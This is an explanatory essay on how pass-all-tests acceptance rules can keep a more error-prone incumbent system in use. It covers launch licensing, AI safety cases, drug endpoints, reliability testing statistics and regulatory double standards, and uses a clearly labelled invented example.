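# When pass-all-tests acceptance criteria block systems safer than the ones in use

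## What is a pass-all-tests rule, and when does it keep a worse system in use?

Regulators licensing medical devices, armies buying vehicles and companies deploying AI systems commonly use acceptance criteria to decide whether a new system is safe enough. An acceptance criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a system must meet before anyone may buy, approve or deploy it, such as a braking distance of no more than 40 metres. A pass-all-tests rule requires a system to meet every one of several criteria, so failing any one test means rejection, however well the system does on the rest. For example, a car that passes on brakes, steering and lights but fails on its horn is rejected.

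A pass-all-tests rule is easy to write and audit, and it prevents a manufacturer from hiding a dangerous fault behind good results on other tests. The rule becomes a problem when the new system (the candidate) would replace a system, process or group of people (the incumbent) already doing the job. Rejecting the candidate then leaves the incumbent in use, and the incumbent may make more errors than the candidate would.

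The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, applied a rule of this kind to commercial spaceflight in the United States until 2016. It considered three ways a failing rocket might hurt people on the ground: debris, toxic release, and the blast wave from a distant explosion. For each hazard separately, the expected number of casualties could not exceed 0.00003 per launch, or 30 in a million. A rocket with almost no debris or toxic risk but a blast figure of 31 in a million would not have met the rule.

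AI assurance has its own version of this rule in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document-evaluation system with four layers of protection. Its owners classified and approved its risks before deployment, it passed more than 95% of its fairness and robustness tests, only approved users can change its parameters, and incidents are logged within 24 hours. The argument is that the system is acceptable because it passes all four layers.

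That argument supports accepting a system that passes all four tests. A pass-all-tests rule also rejects a system that fails any one of them, and that needs its own justification. If incidents took 30 hours to reach the log, the argument as written would fail, but the system might still be much safer than the clerks or older software it would replace.

### Limits, baselines and margins

A fixed limit is a threshold set without considering how well the system already in use performs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly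 acceptable below one in a million.

Few official numbers of this sort exist for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has yet publicly determined what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify that level, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). Developers therefore set many of the thresholds themselves.

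A relative standard measures the candidate against a stated baseline. One example in European transport regulation is GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found AI developers using several baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

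Marginal risk is the risk a system adds or removes relative to a stated baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows the usual way to estimate it. Analysts first estimate the risk in a scenario, such as a cyberattack, in which nobody uses a large language model. They then estimate it again with the attacker using the model, and the difference is the marginal risk.

Koessler and colleagues advise analysts to express the difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also advise analysts to state exactly what the baseline includes, because the same model can look risky compared with a world without AI and harmless compared with a rival's product.

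A hard limit is a requirement that no gain elsewhere can offset. In launch licensing, for example, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged the three limits on expected casualties into one but kept a separate cap on the risk to any single person. For an expendable rocket, that cap is one in a million for each hazard, and an operator must meet it however low the total expected casualties are.

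A fixed limit is hard only if it cannot be waived. The old limits of 30 in a million were fixed, but the FAA could waive them and sometimes did. Under a pass-all-tests rule with no waivers, every criterion becomes a hard limit, whether or not anyone decided it should be.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An organisation handles many cases, and its current system makes three kinds of serious error. A vendor offers a replacement. The organisation has set a limit for each kind of error and will accept only a system that stays within all three.

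| Serious errors per 10,000 cases | Incumbent | Candidate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 25 | 8 | 10 |
| Kind B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Kind C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | none set |

The candidate meets the limits on tests A and B but makes 4 errors on C, where the rule allows 2, so the organisation rejects it. The incumbent went into service before the limits existed, and it stays in use without being tested. It would fail all three tests, with results more than double the limit on two of them.

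Suppose, to keep the question of chance in testing apart, that all these rates are exactly right. The cost of the rejection is then a short multiplication:

cost of rejection = cases per year × (incumbent's error rate − candidate's error rate) × years of delay

At one million cases a year, one year of delay results in 1,000,000 × (40 − 15)/10,000 × 1 = 2,500 more serious errors. This is a net figure, since the candidate would have made 1,700 fewer errors of kind A, 900 fewer of kind B and 100 more of kind C.

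Even if the rejection leads the vendor to repair the fault, the repair may take years to make up for the errors caused by the delay. Reducing C from 4 to 2 prevents 200 errors a year at this volume. If the repair takes a year, the delay causes 2,500 extra errors, which would take twelve and a half years of use to offset. If the vendor could have made the same repair with the candidate already running, the delay had no benefit.

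A better defence of the rule, which the formula leaves out, is that the prospect of rejection gives vendors a reason to improve their systems before submitting them. This may be why the candidate's A and B figures are so low. If an organisation is known to overlook one failure, the next vendor could submit a system with two. The strength of this defence depends on how vendors actually respond, which can't be determined from the invented figures. To justify the rule in this example, the effect would have to prevent at least 2,500 errors for each year of delay.

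### Four conditions that must hold together

A pass-all-tests rule keeps a worse system in use only when four things are true at once:

- the candidate replaces something;
- the incumbent is exempt from the tests;
- rejection leaves the incumbent in place;
- the candidate is in fact safer overall.

Rejecting a candidate avoids errors when it would not replace an existing system. If the candidate in the example started an activity that nobody had carried out before, all of its 15 errors per 10,000 cases would be additional, and accepting it would add 1,500 errors a year. There might still be good reasons to accept it, but they would have to come from the benefits of the new activity, since there would be no reduction in errors.

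SpaceX's first launch from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California shows how differently a single failed test looks in that situation. In July 2013 the company asked for an exemption from the blast limit for a new version of its Falcon 9 rocket. Layers of warm air over the base often reflect a shock wave back towards the ground, and the US Air Force put the chance of failure at nearly 50% for each of the rocket's first two flights. There was almost no chance that daytime weather in September would satisfy the limit, but the debris and toxic risks were very low.

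The FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013) let the blast risk exceed 30 in a million as long as the combined risk from all three hazards stayed within 100 in a million, the limit the Air Force and NASA already applied to government launches. Under the waiver, the rocket could fly about 40% of the time that month.

The launch was in almost the same position as the candidate, with two good results, one bad one and a tolerable total. But it was not replacing a more dangerous launch. If the FAA had refused, the satellite would have waited, and people near the base would have faced no risk from it. The harm from a needless refusal fell on the launch business and its customers, so the FAA did not have to estimate how many casualties the old rule had caused by keeping rockets on the ground. When it made the combined limit permanent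 in 2016, it put the savings from fewer waivers at between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

It is not always clear from a system alone whether it replaces anything. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a detector for melanoma, a skin cancer. If a hospital uses it in place of yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, they argue, it has to do better than dermatologists. If it only supports general practitioners, who currently refer patients when they happen to notice something suspicious, a lower level of performance may be enough. An entirely new procedure has no existing practice to compare it with, so somebody must decide directly which harms are acceptable. Similarly, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline in the ordinary sense.

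Much of the harm in the example arises because the system already in use is exempt from the tests. If the organisation applied its three limits to that system too, it would fail, and the organisation would have to either replace it or admit that the limits were stricter than it was willing to live by. A current system that did pass could make at most 17 errors per 10,000 cases, the sum of the three limits. Rejecting a candidate that makes 15 would then lead to at most 2 extra errors per 10,000 cases, or 200 a year instead of 2,500. Testing both systems does not guarantee that the organisation chooses the better one, but it limits how many extra errors the wrong choice can cause.

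Written rules seldom exempt the system already in use from testing. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI systems enter fields where the incumbent, whether a human workflow, older automation or another AI system, was never rigorously validated.

For the rule to keep a worse system in use, rejection must also leave the incumbent running. If the organisation has a second candidate that passes every test, it can reject the first without loss. If it stops handling cases until a system passes, it avoids the incumbent's 40 errors but loses any benefit the service provided. If the vendor can repair the fault and return within a week, the delay is about a fiftieth of a year, and the number of errors it causes falls to roughly 50. The formula is as sensitive to the length of the delay as to the gap in safety, and acceptance authorities often have more control over the delay.

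If the candidate is not safer than the system in use, rejecting it was correct. In the example, the claim that it is safer rests on adding up three kinds of error as though they were equally bad, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about the ordinary accuracy score in machine learning, which counts a missed melanoma and a harmless mole sent for examination as one mistake each. Per 10,000 cases, the candidate makes 26 fewer errors of kinds A and B and one more of kind C. Even if C errors are worse, the candidate is still safer as long as one C error does less harm than 26 of the others.

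A ratio like that is realistic in some fields, for instance if A and B are recoverable delays and C is a death. An organisation in such a field would have good reason to make the limit on C a hard one. But the incumbent makes 3 errors of kind C and the limit is 2, so keeping it instead of the candidate would still break the limit, though by a smaller margin.

Anyone who knows the organisation can find out whether a candidate would replace an existing system, whether the incumbent faces the same tests and what will happen after a rejection. Finding out which system is safer overall is harder because it requires measuring both. The example gives the incumbent's 40 errors, but a real organisation that never tests its incumbent has no such figure, so it cannot work out how much safety it lost by rejecting the candidate.

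## How often does such a rule reject a system that is good enough?

The invented example assumed that the organisation knew every error rate exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them from a test, and chance can make any system look better or worse than it is. Suppose the vendor repairs the candidate so that it meets every requirement, making 8 errors of kind A, 3 of kind B and 1 of kind C per 10,000 cases, against limits of 10, 5 and 2. The organisation runs it on 10,000 cases and applies the limits to the error counts.

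The count for A will stay within its limit about 82% of the time, and the counts for B and C will each do so about 92% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 69% chance of passing all three, so the organisation would have an almost one-in-three chance of rejecting a system that meets all its requirements. If the organisation tested 100,000 cases instead, with limits ten times as high, the same system would pass more than 98% of the time.

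### Multiplying the pass rates

Tests are independent when the result of one gives no information about the results of the others. A system's chance of passing all of them is then the product of its chances of passing each one. If it passes each of k tests with probability p, it passes all of them with probability p^k.

An acceptable system with a 95% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of passing all twenty. With fifty tests, the chance is about 8%.

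| Number of tests | Passes all, at 95% per test | Passes all, at 99% per test | Rate each test needs for a 90% overall pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.8% |

For an acceptable system to have a 90% chance of passing all twenty tests, each test may wrongly fail it only about once in 200 attempts, instead of once in 20. Testers can reach that rate by collecting more data for each test. Otherwise, the vendor has to build a system well inside every limit.

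Most real tests overlap, which makes a good system more likely to pass them all. A system that reads one set of badly scanned documents well will probably do well on a similar set. If the twenty scores follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of passing all twenty rises from 36% to about 66%. If the tests all measure the same thing, it rises to 95%, but then nineteen of them are redundant. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. A fraud filter that does well at catching fraud may do badly at sparing honest customers, and when failures rarely coincide, the rule rejects more systems than it would if failures were independent.

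Allowing one failure in twenty independent tests raises the same acceptable system's chance of passing to 74%. Allowing a failure makes sense only if the organisation can live with it on any one of the twenty tests, which it could not do if one of them enforced a hard limit.

Drug regulators face the same multiplication. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a drug to succeed on two outcomes, or endpoints, to count as effective. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints. The chance of detecting both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so an effective drug would fail 36% of the time. The FDA recommends making the trial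 large enough to have about a 90% chance on each endpoint, and advises companies to think carefully before requiring more than two endpoints unless the extra ones are clinically very important. With five independent endpoints at 80% each, an effective drug would have a 33% chance of passing.

### Why the rule needs no correction for multiple tests

Statisticians usually worry that multiple tests make approval too easy, rather than too hard. If success on any one endpoint is enough for approval, each added endpoint gives a useless drug another chance to succeed by luck. The FDA calculates that if this chance is 2.5% with one endpoint, it is about 5% with two independent endpoints and 22% with ten. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter.

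A pass-all-tests rule needs no such correction, as Berger explains in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980 report, journal article 1982). His example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standards body listed nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, 15,000 cycles of surface abrasion and a flammability test. The buyer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a fabric that fails to meet any one of the requirements. Berger tests each property separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test.

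An unacceptable fabric falls below the standard on at least one property. To be accepted, it must pass the test for that property, which is designed to pass such a fabric at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other eight tests as well cannot raise that chance. The overall risk of false acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however many tests there are and however their results are correlated.

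The risk of accepting a substandard fabric comes close to 5% only when one property just misses its standard and the rest are excellent. If the tests are independent, a fabric that just misses three standards would pass all three about once in 8,000 attempts. So the buyer usually gets more protection than it asked for, but rejects good fabric as a result.

Berger also drew on a theorem Erich Lehmann proved in 1952, which shows that, under certain conditions, no other rule in a broad class rejects fewer good products while keeping the same protection against accepting bad ones. This is compatible with the 36% figure above, because the lowest achievable rate of false rejection can still be high. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) presents a test outside that class for normally distributed measurements. It accepts good products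 more often than the standard likelihood ratio test, with the same limit on false acceptance.

Loosening each test slightly would reduce false rejection. For trials with two required endpoints, some people have suggested that the FDA allow an error rate of 6% or 7% on each instead of 5%. The FDA refuses because it regards each endpoint as critical and a looser test would weaken the evidence on each. Berger's worst case supports the refusal, because a drug with a large effect on headache and none on nausea would have a 6% or 7% chance of approval as a treatment for both under the looser tests.

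All of this depends on Berger's opening premise that a product is acceptable only if every property meets its standard. That premise is reasonable for fabric that can catch fire. It does not fit the candidate with 15 errors per 10,000 cases against the incumbent's 40, because an organisation could sensibly prefer that candidate even if it missed one limit. The intersection-union test works as intended, but it tests the wrong hypothesis for an organisation that would accept more errors of one kind in exchange for fewer of another.

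### Tests that allow no failures

Many single tests are themselves pass-all-tests rules. In a zero-failure demonstration, engineers run a system a set number of times and reject it if it fails once. The number of trials comes from a formula known as the success-run theorem, which *Reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021), a statistical tutorial, gives as:

number of trials = log(1 − confidence) / log(reliability)

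Reliability here is the probability that one trial succeeds. To show 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a test that allows no failures needs enough trials that a system with exactly 99% reliability would pass at most 5% of the time. Such a system succeeds in n trials in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299.

The plan needs few trials for the protection it gives, but it often rejects systems that are only moderately better than required. A system with 99.5% reliability fails half as often as the limit allows, yet it passes all 299 trials only about 22% of the time. A system with 99.9% reliability, which fails a tenth as often as the limit allows, passes about 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system can fail only about once in 2,800 trials, a failure rate 28 times lower than the limit.

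A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same protection against a bad system and rejects good ones less often. Under each plan below, a system that is 99% reliable has a 5% chance of passing.

| True reliability | 299 trials, no failures | 473 trials, up to 1 failure | 1,049 trials, up to 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 99% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% | 32% | 57% |
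| 99.9% | 74% | 92% | over 99% |

Engineers choose the zero-failure plan because it needs the fewest trials. *Reliability Demonstration Test Planning*, from the software company JMP, recommends it mainly for systems whose true reliability is much better than the level they have to demonstrate. A vendor with such a system saves 750 trials by choosing the shortest plan over the longest, but the same choice cuts the chance of passing by more than half for a system that is 99.5% reliable.

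The zero-failure plan has another drawback when the decision is whether to replace an existing system. O'Reilly's *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, an engineering book chapter, explains that a test without failures gives only a lower bound on reliability, not an estimate of it. A clean run of 299 trials supports the claim that a system is at least 99% reliable, but it can't show whether that system is better than an incumbent with 99.3% reliability.

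### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Plotting each column of that table with true reliability on the horizontal axis and the chance of passing on the vertical axis gives that plan's operating characteristic curve. For an ideal test, the curve would be a step, at 0% for every system below the requirement and 100% for every system above it. Real curves rise gradually, and more data makes them steeper.

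Two points on the curve give the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a system that is not good enough, and the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting one that is. For the zero-failure plan, the consumer's risk at 99% reliability is 5% and the producer's risk at 99.5% is 78%. Fixing the consumer's risk and the number of trials also fixes the producer's risk.

The US Department of Defense faces this choice whenever it tests a new weapon or vehicle. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Research Council study, found it unclear how the department allowed for uncertainty in such tests. It examined two possible rules, both of which use a confidence interval, the range of reliabilities that the test data make plausible.

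The panel warned that if the whole interval has to lie above the requirement, the test will often fail systems that meet it, because operational tests are short and the intervals wide. If the interval only has to include the requirement, the department will accept many bad systems, and its programme offices will have a reason to run small tests. For example, suppose the requirement is 99% and the testers reject a system only if one that just meets the requirement would have that many failures or more at most 5% of the time. A system with 97% reliability fails three times as often as the requirement allows, yet it would pass a test of 100 trials about 65% of the time and a test of 30 trials about 77% of the time.

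The panel preferred that officials instead name the lowest reliability at which the system would still be worth buying. They would then set the required level of confidence by weighing the consequences of rejecting a suitable system against those of accepting an unsuitable one. The panel added that a war might justify fielding a system that had missed even that level.

Vendors who expect a strict test can build in extra reliability. The National Research Council describes systems designed to exceed their requirement so that they are less likely to fail the operational test. The extra reliability is a benefit, and it supports the argument that the prospect of rejection improves what vendors submit. But the margin a vendor needs depends on the length of the test and has little to do with what users need. Under the 299-trial plan, that margin is the factor of 28 calculated above.

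### What a comparison costs

An organisation could instead test the candidate against the incumbent and accept whichever fails less often. This removes the need for a fixed limit, but it takes many more trials. A standard formula gives the approximate number for each system:

trials per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 trials of each system, or 4,600 in all. If long records already establish that the incumbent fails 2% of the time, only the candidate needs testing, which takes about 1,300 trials.

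That is still more than four times as many trials as the zero-failure plan needs, but the comparison is more useful because it tests whether the candidate is better than the incumbent. A candidate with a 1% failure rate would halve the failures of an incumbent with a 2% rate. It has an 80% chance of showing its advantage in the comparison, but only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Existing records can reduce the number of new trials only if they count failures in the same way as the new test and cover equally difficult cases.

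The number of cases needed to compare two systems depends heavily on what is being compared. In the invented example, the unrepaired candidate makes 15 errors per 10,000 cases and the incumbent makes 40, a difference that takes about 6,900 cases per system to detect. For errors of kind C, the rates are 4 and 3 per 10,000, and detecting that difference takes about 550,000 cases per system. The organisation could therefore establish with relatively few cases that the candidate makes fewer errors in total, but it might never be able to test enough cases to confirm that the candidate is worse on C. A non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether the new system is worse by more than a stated margin, is practical when the margin is wide, but a narrow margin again requires a very large number of cases.

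### Failures too rare to count

When failures are rare, the number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate. Telling a system that fails once in 10,000 trials from one that fails twice takes about 235,000 trials of each, and telling one failure in a million from two takes about 23.5 million. In both cases the testers have to see about 23 failures from the better system and 46 from the worse one, so nobody would want to finish the comparison if each failure were a death. The same arithmetic explains why proving a driverless car safe by test driving alone would take so many miles.

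A fixed limit on the failure rate has the same problem. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Suppose the testers can run only 3,000 and treat a clean run as a pass. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials, 100 times the limit, would pass about 74% of the time. When failures are rare and severe, false acceptance is therefore the more likely mistake. False rejections come mostly from tests for common, milder faults.

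One way to get more information from each trial is to record a measurement instead of a pass or fail. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), trains its staff to do this wherever they can. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) gives the example of a chemical detector that must raise the alarm within one minute at least 85% of the time. Testers can record how long each detection took, because under pass/fail scoring an alarm after 5 seconds counts the same as one after 58. For a missile, they can record the distance by which it missed instead of hit or miss. The method works only if the measurement is reliably linked to the failure people care about, and testers can only guess at that link for a failure nobody has yet seen.

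Medical trials often combine several rare events into one measure. The FDA describes heart trials that count the first heart attack, stroke or death in each patient as a single outcome, because each event alone may be too rare for a trial of reasonable size. Adding up kinds A, B and C in the invented example combines rare events in the same way. The FDA also warns that a drug might improve the combined figure by preventing the mildest event while making the gravest one more common. It therefore wants trial reports to show each component separately, even where the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

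Evidence from outside the test can help too. The National Research Council suggests combining a system's test results with data on its components, earlier versions and similar systems, as long as the analysts document their method and check how much the result depends on their assumptions. It warns that data from different test conditions are hard to combine.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The usual error rates are conventions. Most drug trials allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work and a 10% or 20% chance of missing one that does. An organisation that can put a figure on the harm of each mistake can choose its own rates, by looking for the rule with the smallest expected harm:

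expected harm = P(bad) × P(accept a bad one) × harm of false acceptance + P(good) × P(reject a good one) × harm of false rejection

Suppose that half of the candidates taking the 299-trial test have 99% reliability, which is not good enough, and half have 99.9%, which is. Allowing no failures accepts 5% of the bad candidates and rejects 26% of the good ones. Allowing one failure accepts 20% of the bad and rejects 4% of the good. The zero-failure rule therefore does less expected harm only if accepting a bad candidate is more than about one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one. If nine in ten candidates are good, accepting a bad one must be more than about thirteen times as harmful. The stricter rule can be right in either case, depending on how the two harms compare and how many of the vendors' candidates are good.

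In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) applied this method to drug approval. They assumed that a new drug was equally likely to work or to have only side effects. They estimated the harm of approving a useless drug from US data on the side effects of medical treatment, which gave a severity of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is death. They estimated the harm of rejecting an effective drug from the severity of the disease, calculated from its deaths and disability. They also counted harm during the trial, such as the delay for patients waiting for a drug that works. They calculated the best trial size and threshold for each of 25 leading causes of death.

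| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting an effective one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The accepted chance of approving an ineffective drug varies more than twentyfold across the 25 diseases, and for diabetes and prostate cancer it is stricter than the conventional 2.5%. The chance of rejecting an effective drug varies little and is below 2% for all but one disease, far lower than the conventional 10% or 20%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from a conventional trial with a 10% chance of rejecting an effective drug. They found that it would be the best design for a mild disease, with a severity of 0.02, that affects about 17,500 Americans.

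In the final version, published under the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The contrast between diseases is more dependable than the exact figures. Counting the full severity of the disease as the loss from every wrongly rejected drug probably overstates that loss, because most effective drugs relieve only part of a disease. A lower figure would make the best thresholds stricter. Using one side-effect figure for every drug is also crude.

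Asking patients is another way to measure the two harms. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best threshold was 3.2%, close to the convention, with a 17% chance of rejecting an effective device. For riskier devices, or for patients who disliked risk more than most, the best threshold could fall below 2.5%. Several device makers helped fund the study and employed some of its authors, though FDA staff were also co-authors. The result gives little support to the idea that approval thresholds are generally far too strict.

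The FDA has begun to allow this kind of reasoning in drug trials. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), keeps 2.5% as the usual default. But the alternatives it lists include a criterion that minimises the expected loss from both kinds of mistake, accounting for how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

Such methods need a prior, a probability assigned before the trial begins, and a common objection is that a prior is only somebody's opinion. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a reply to critics, endorses the FDA's description of the prior as information from before the study and points out that conventional trials already use such information to decide how many patients to recruit. An acceptance authority would naturally base its prior on its own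 record of how earlier candidates turned out. But that record is lopsided, because rejected systems seldom enter service. It will eventually show which accepted systems proved dangerous, but the authority may never learn that it rejected a good one.

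## Why are new systems judged more strictly than the ones they would replace?

An acceptance authority with such a lopsided record has little reason to relax its rules. Peter Huber, an American lawyer and engineer, argued that a similar imbalance had shaped US law on health and safety. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Huber (1983) distinguished standard setting, which lets people carry on with an activity until an agency tells them to do it more safely, from screening, which requires them to get the agency's permission before they start.

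Congress mostly had agencies set standards for old risks and screen new ones in advance. Agencies set standards for cars and coal burning, but aircraft needed approval and nuclear plants needed licenses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screened new pesticides and largely left the old ones alone. The FDA likewise screened food additives but exempted natural foods and a list of substances "generally recognized as safe", which were already familiar when it polled scientists in the late 1950s.

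### How the procedures favour the incumbent

The first advantage is the burden of proof. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a workplace limit for benzene, a carcinogen, it wanted employers to prove that exposure to carcinogens was safe. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that OSHA had to show that the limit would reduce a significant risk. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a new food additive without showing any risk, because the applicant must prove that the additive is safe. So when nobody knows how dangerous a product is, regulators leave it on sale if it is old and keep it off the market if it is new.

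Evidence also costs money, and the applicant pays for it under screening. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests, but its maker expects to earn only $19 million from it. The maker never submits the pesticide, even if it is completely safe, so it doesn't appear in any record of rejections. Screening also favours large projects, because licensing one 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant costs less than licensing two 500-megawatt plants. A standard-setting agency has to gather its own evidence, so it concentrates on the largest hazards and often ignores small ones.

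Regulatory delay favors products already in use over new ones. If a product needs an agency's approval before it can be sold, the applicant earns nothing from its research during the review, and its patents move closer to expiring. But when an agency is setting standards for products already on the market, existing firms can keep selling and put off the cost of complying until it finishes, so they have a reason to fight it in court for as long as they can.

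Huber thought another difference mattered most. The law usually limits how much an agency can make existing industries spend, but laws that screen new products rarely include such a limit. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld an OSHA limit on cotton dust that, by OSHA's estimate, would leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter limit would have cost the industry more than the law allowed.

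These laws also tended to stop agencies from comparing a new product with the one it would replace. Congress had passed a special act to keep the sweetener saccharin legal, although scientists thought it carried some risk. The FDA approved a rival, aspartame, after ten years of delay, and only because aspartame met a fixed limit. The agency could not lawfully have approved it just for being safer than saccharin. The United States had also banned the sweetener cyclamate, while Canada allowed cyclamate and banned saccharin. Unless cyclamate and saccharin were equally risky, one country had banned the safer sweetener and kept the more dangerous one.

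### Who notices the loss

Huber attributed the double standard to a belief in Congress that almost nothing is lost by keeping a new product off the market. If an agency bans a familiar product, the makers and customers protest. If it keeps a new product out, industry learns to avoid the field, and the consumers who would have benefited "don't know it". Huber found other explanations less convincing, including ignorance about new hazards and rivalry between old and new industrial regions. He pointed out that old hazards, such as asbestos and wood fires, were also poorly understood.

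The people who gain from the double standard know that they do. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews rules that are stricter for newer equipment. These rules raise the cost of entering an industry, which protects existing firms from competition and gives them a reason to lobby for such rules. Environmental groups often support strict rules for new plants too, because they look like progress.

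Stavins also gives two better reasons for more lenient rules for old equipment. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules after a firm has invested can seem unfair. Both are good reasons to give the owner of an old plant time to adapt, but much weaker reasons for an exemption with no end date.

### The precautionary principle

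Lawmakers and campaigners often defend strict treatment of new technology with the precautionary principle. In its weak form, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction against a serious threat. Sunstein (2002) accepts this form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, and the governments that signed the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment accepted it too. The strong form requires strict regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Under one version, an activity that might cause substantial harm is banned until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

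Sunstein objects that the strong principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Refusing a new drug may leave patients to die of a disease it would have treated. Refusing nuclear power probably means burning more coal, which has its own dangers. Nobody can prove that these refusals are harmless, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid them too.

Sunstein argues that people still find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. People take the present situation as their starting point, so they count harm from a new product as a loss and hardly notice continuing harm from an old one. This fits Huber's explanation, and it suggests that regulators could make the same mistake without any pressure from industry.

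Supporters could avoid Sunstein's contradiction by applying the principle only to new activities, but it would then give clear answers only because it exempted the incumbent. Some supporters reply instead that conflicts between two health risks are rare, and that most decisions weigh health against money. That reply doesn't cover replacing an incumbent that also causes harm, where there is a risk on both sides by definition. It does fit Sunstein's own example of arsenic in drinking water, where a stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between six and a little over a hundred lives.

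### What happened to old cars

Huber offered examples of the double standard but did not measure its effects. The best measurements come from pollution rules, which seldom reject a product outright but make new equipment more expensive, so owners keep their old equipment longer.

Stricter emission limits for new cars can keep old cars in use longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who studied it in American cars in 1982. A stricter limit raises the price of new cars, so more buyers choose used ones. Used cars become more valuable, so owners repair some they would otherwise have scrapped. If old cars are much dirtier than new ones, total pollution can rise.

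Gruenspecht examined the US limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides for 1981 models. He estimated from market data how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, then combined this with a separate estimate of what the limits added to the cost of a car. According to Stavins, he found that the rules cut new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than without the stricter limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides fell from the start. The early increases ended as the old cars wore out, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% below the level expected without the limits and hydrocarbons were 15% below it.

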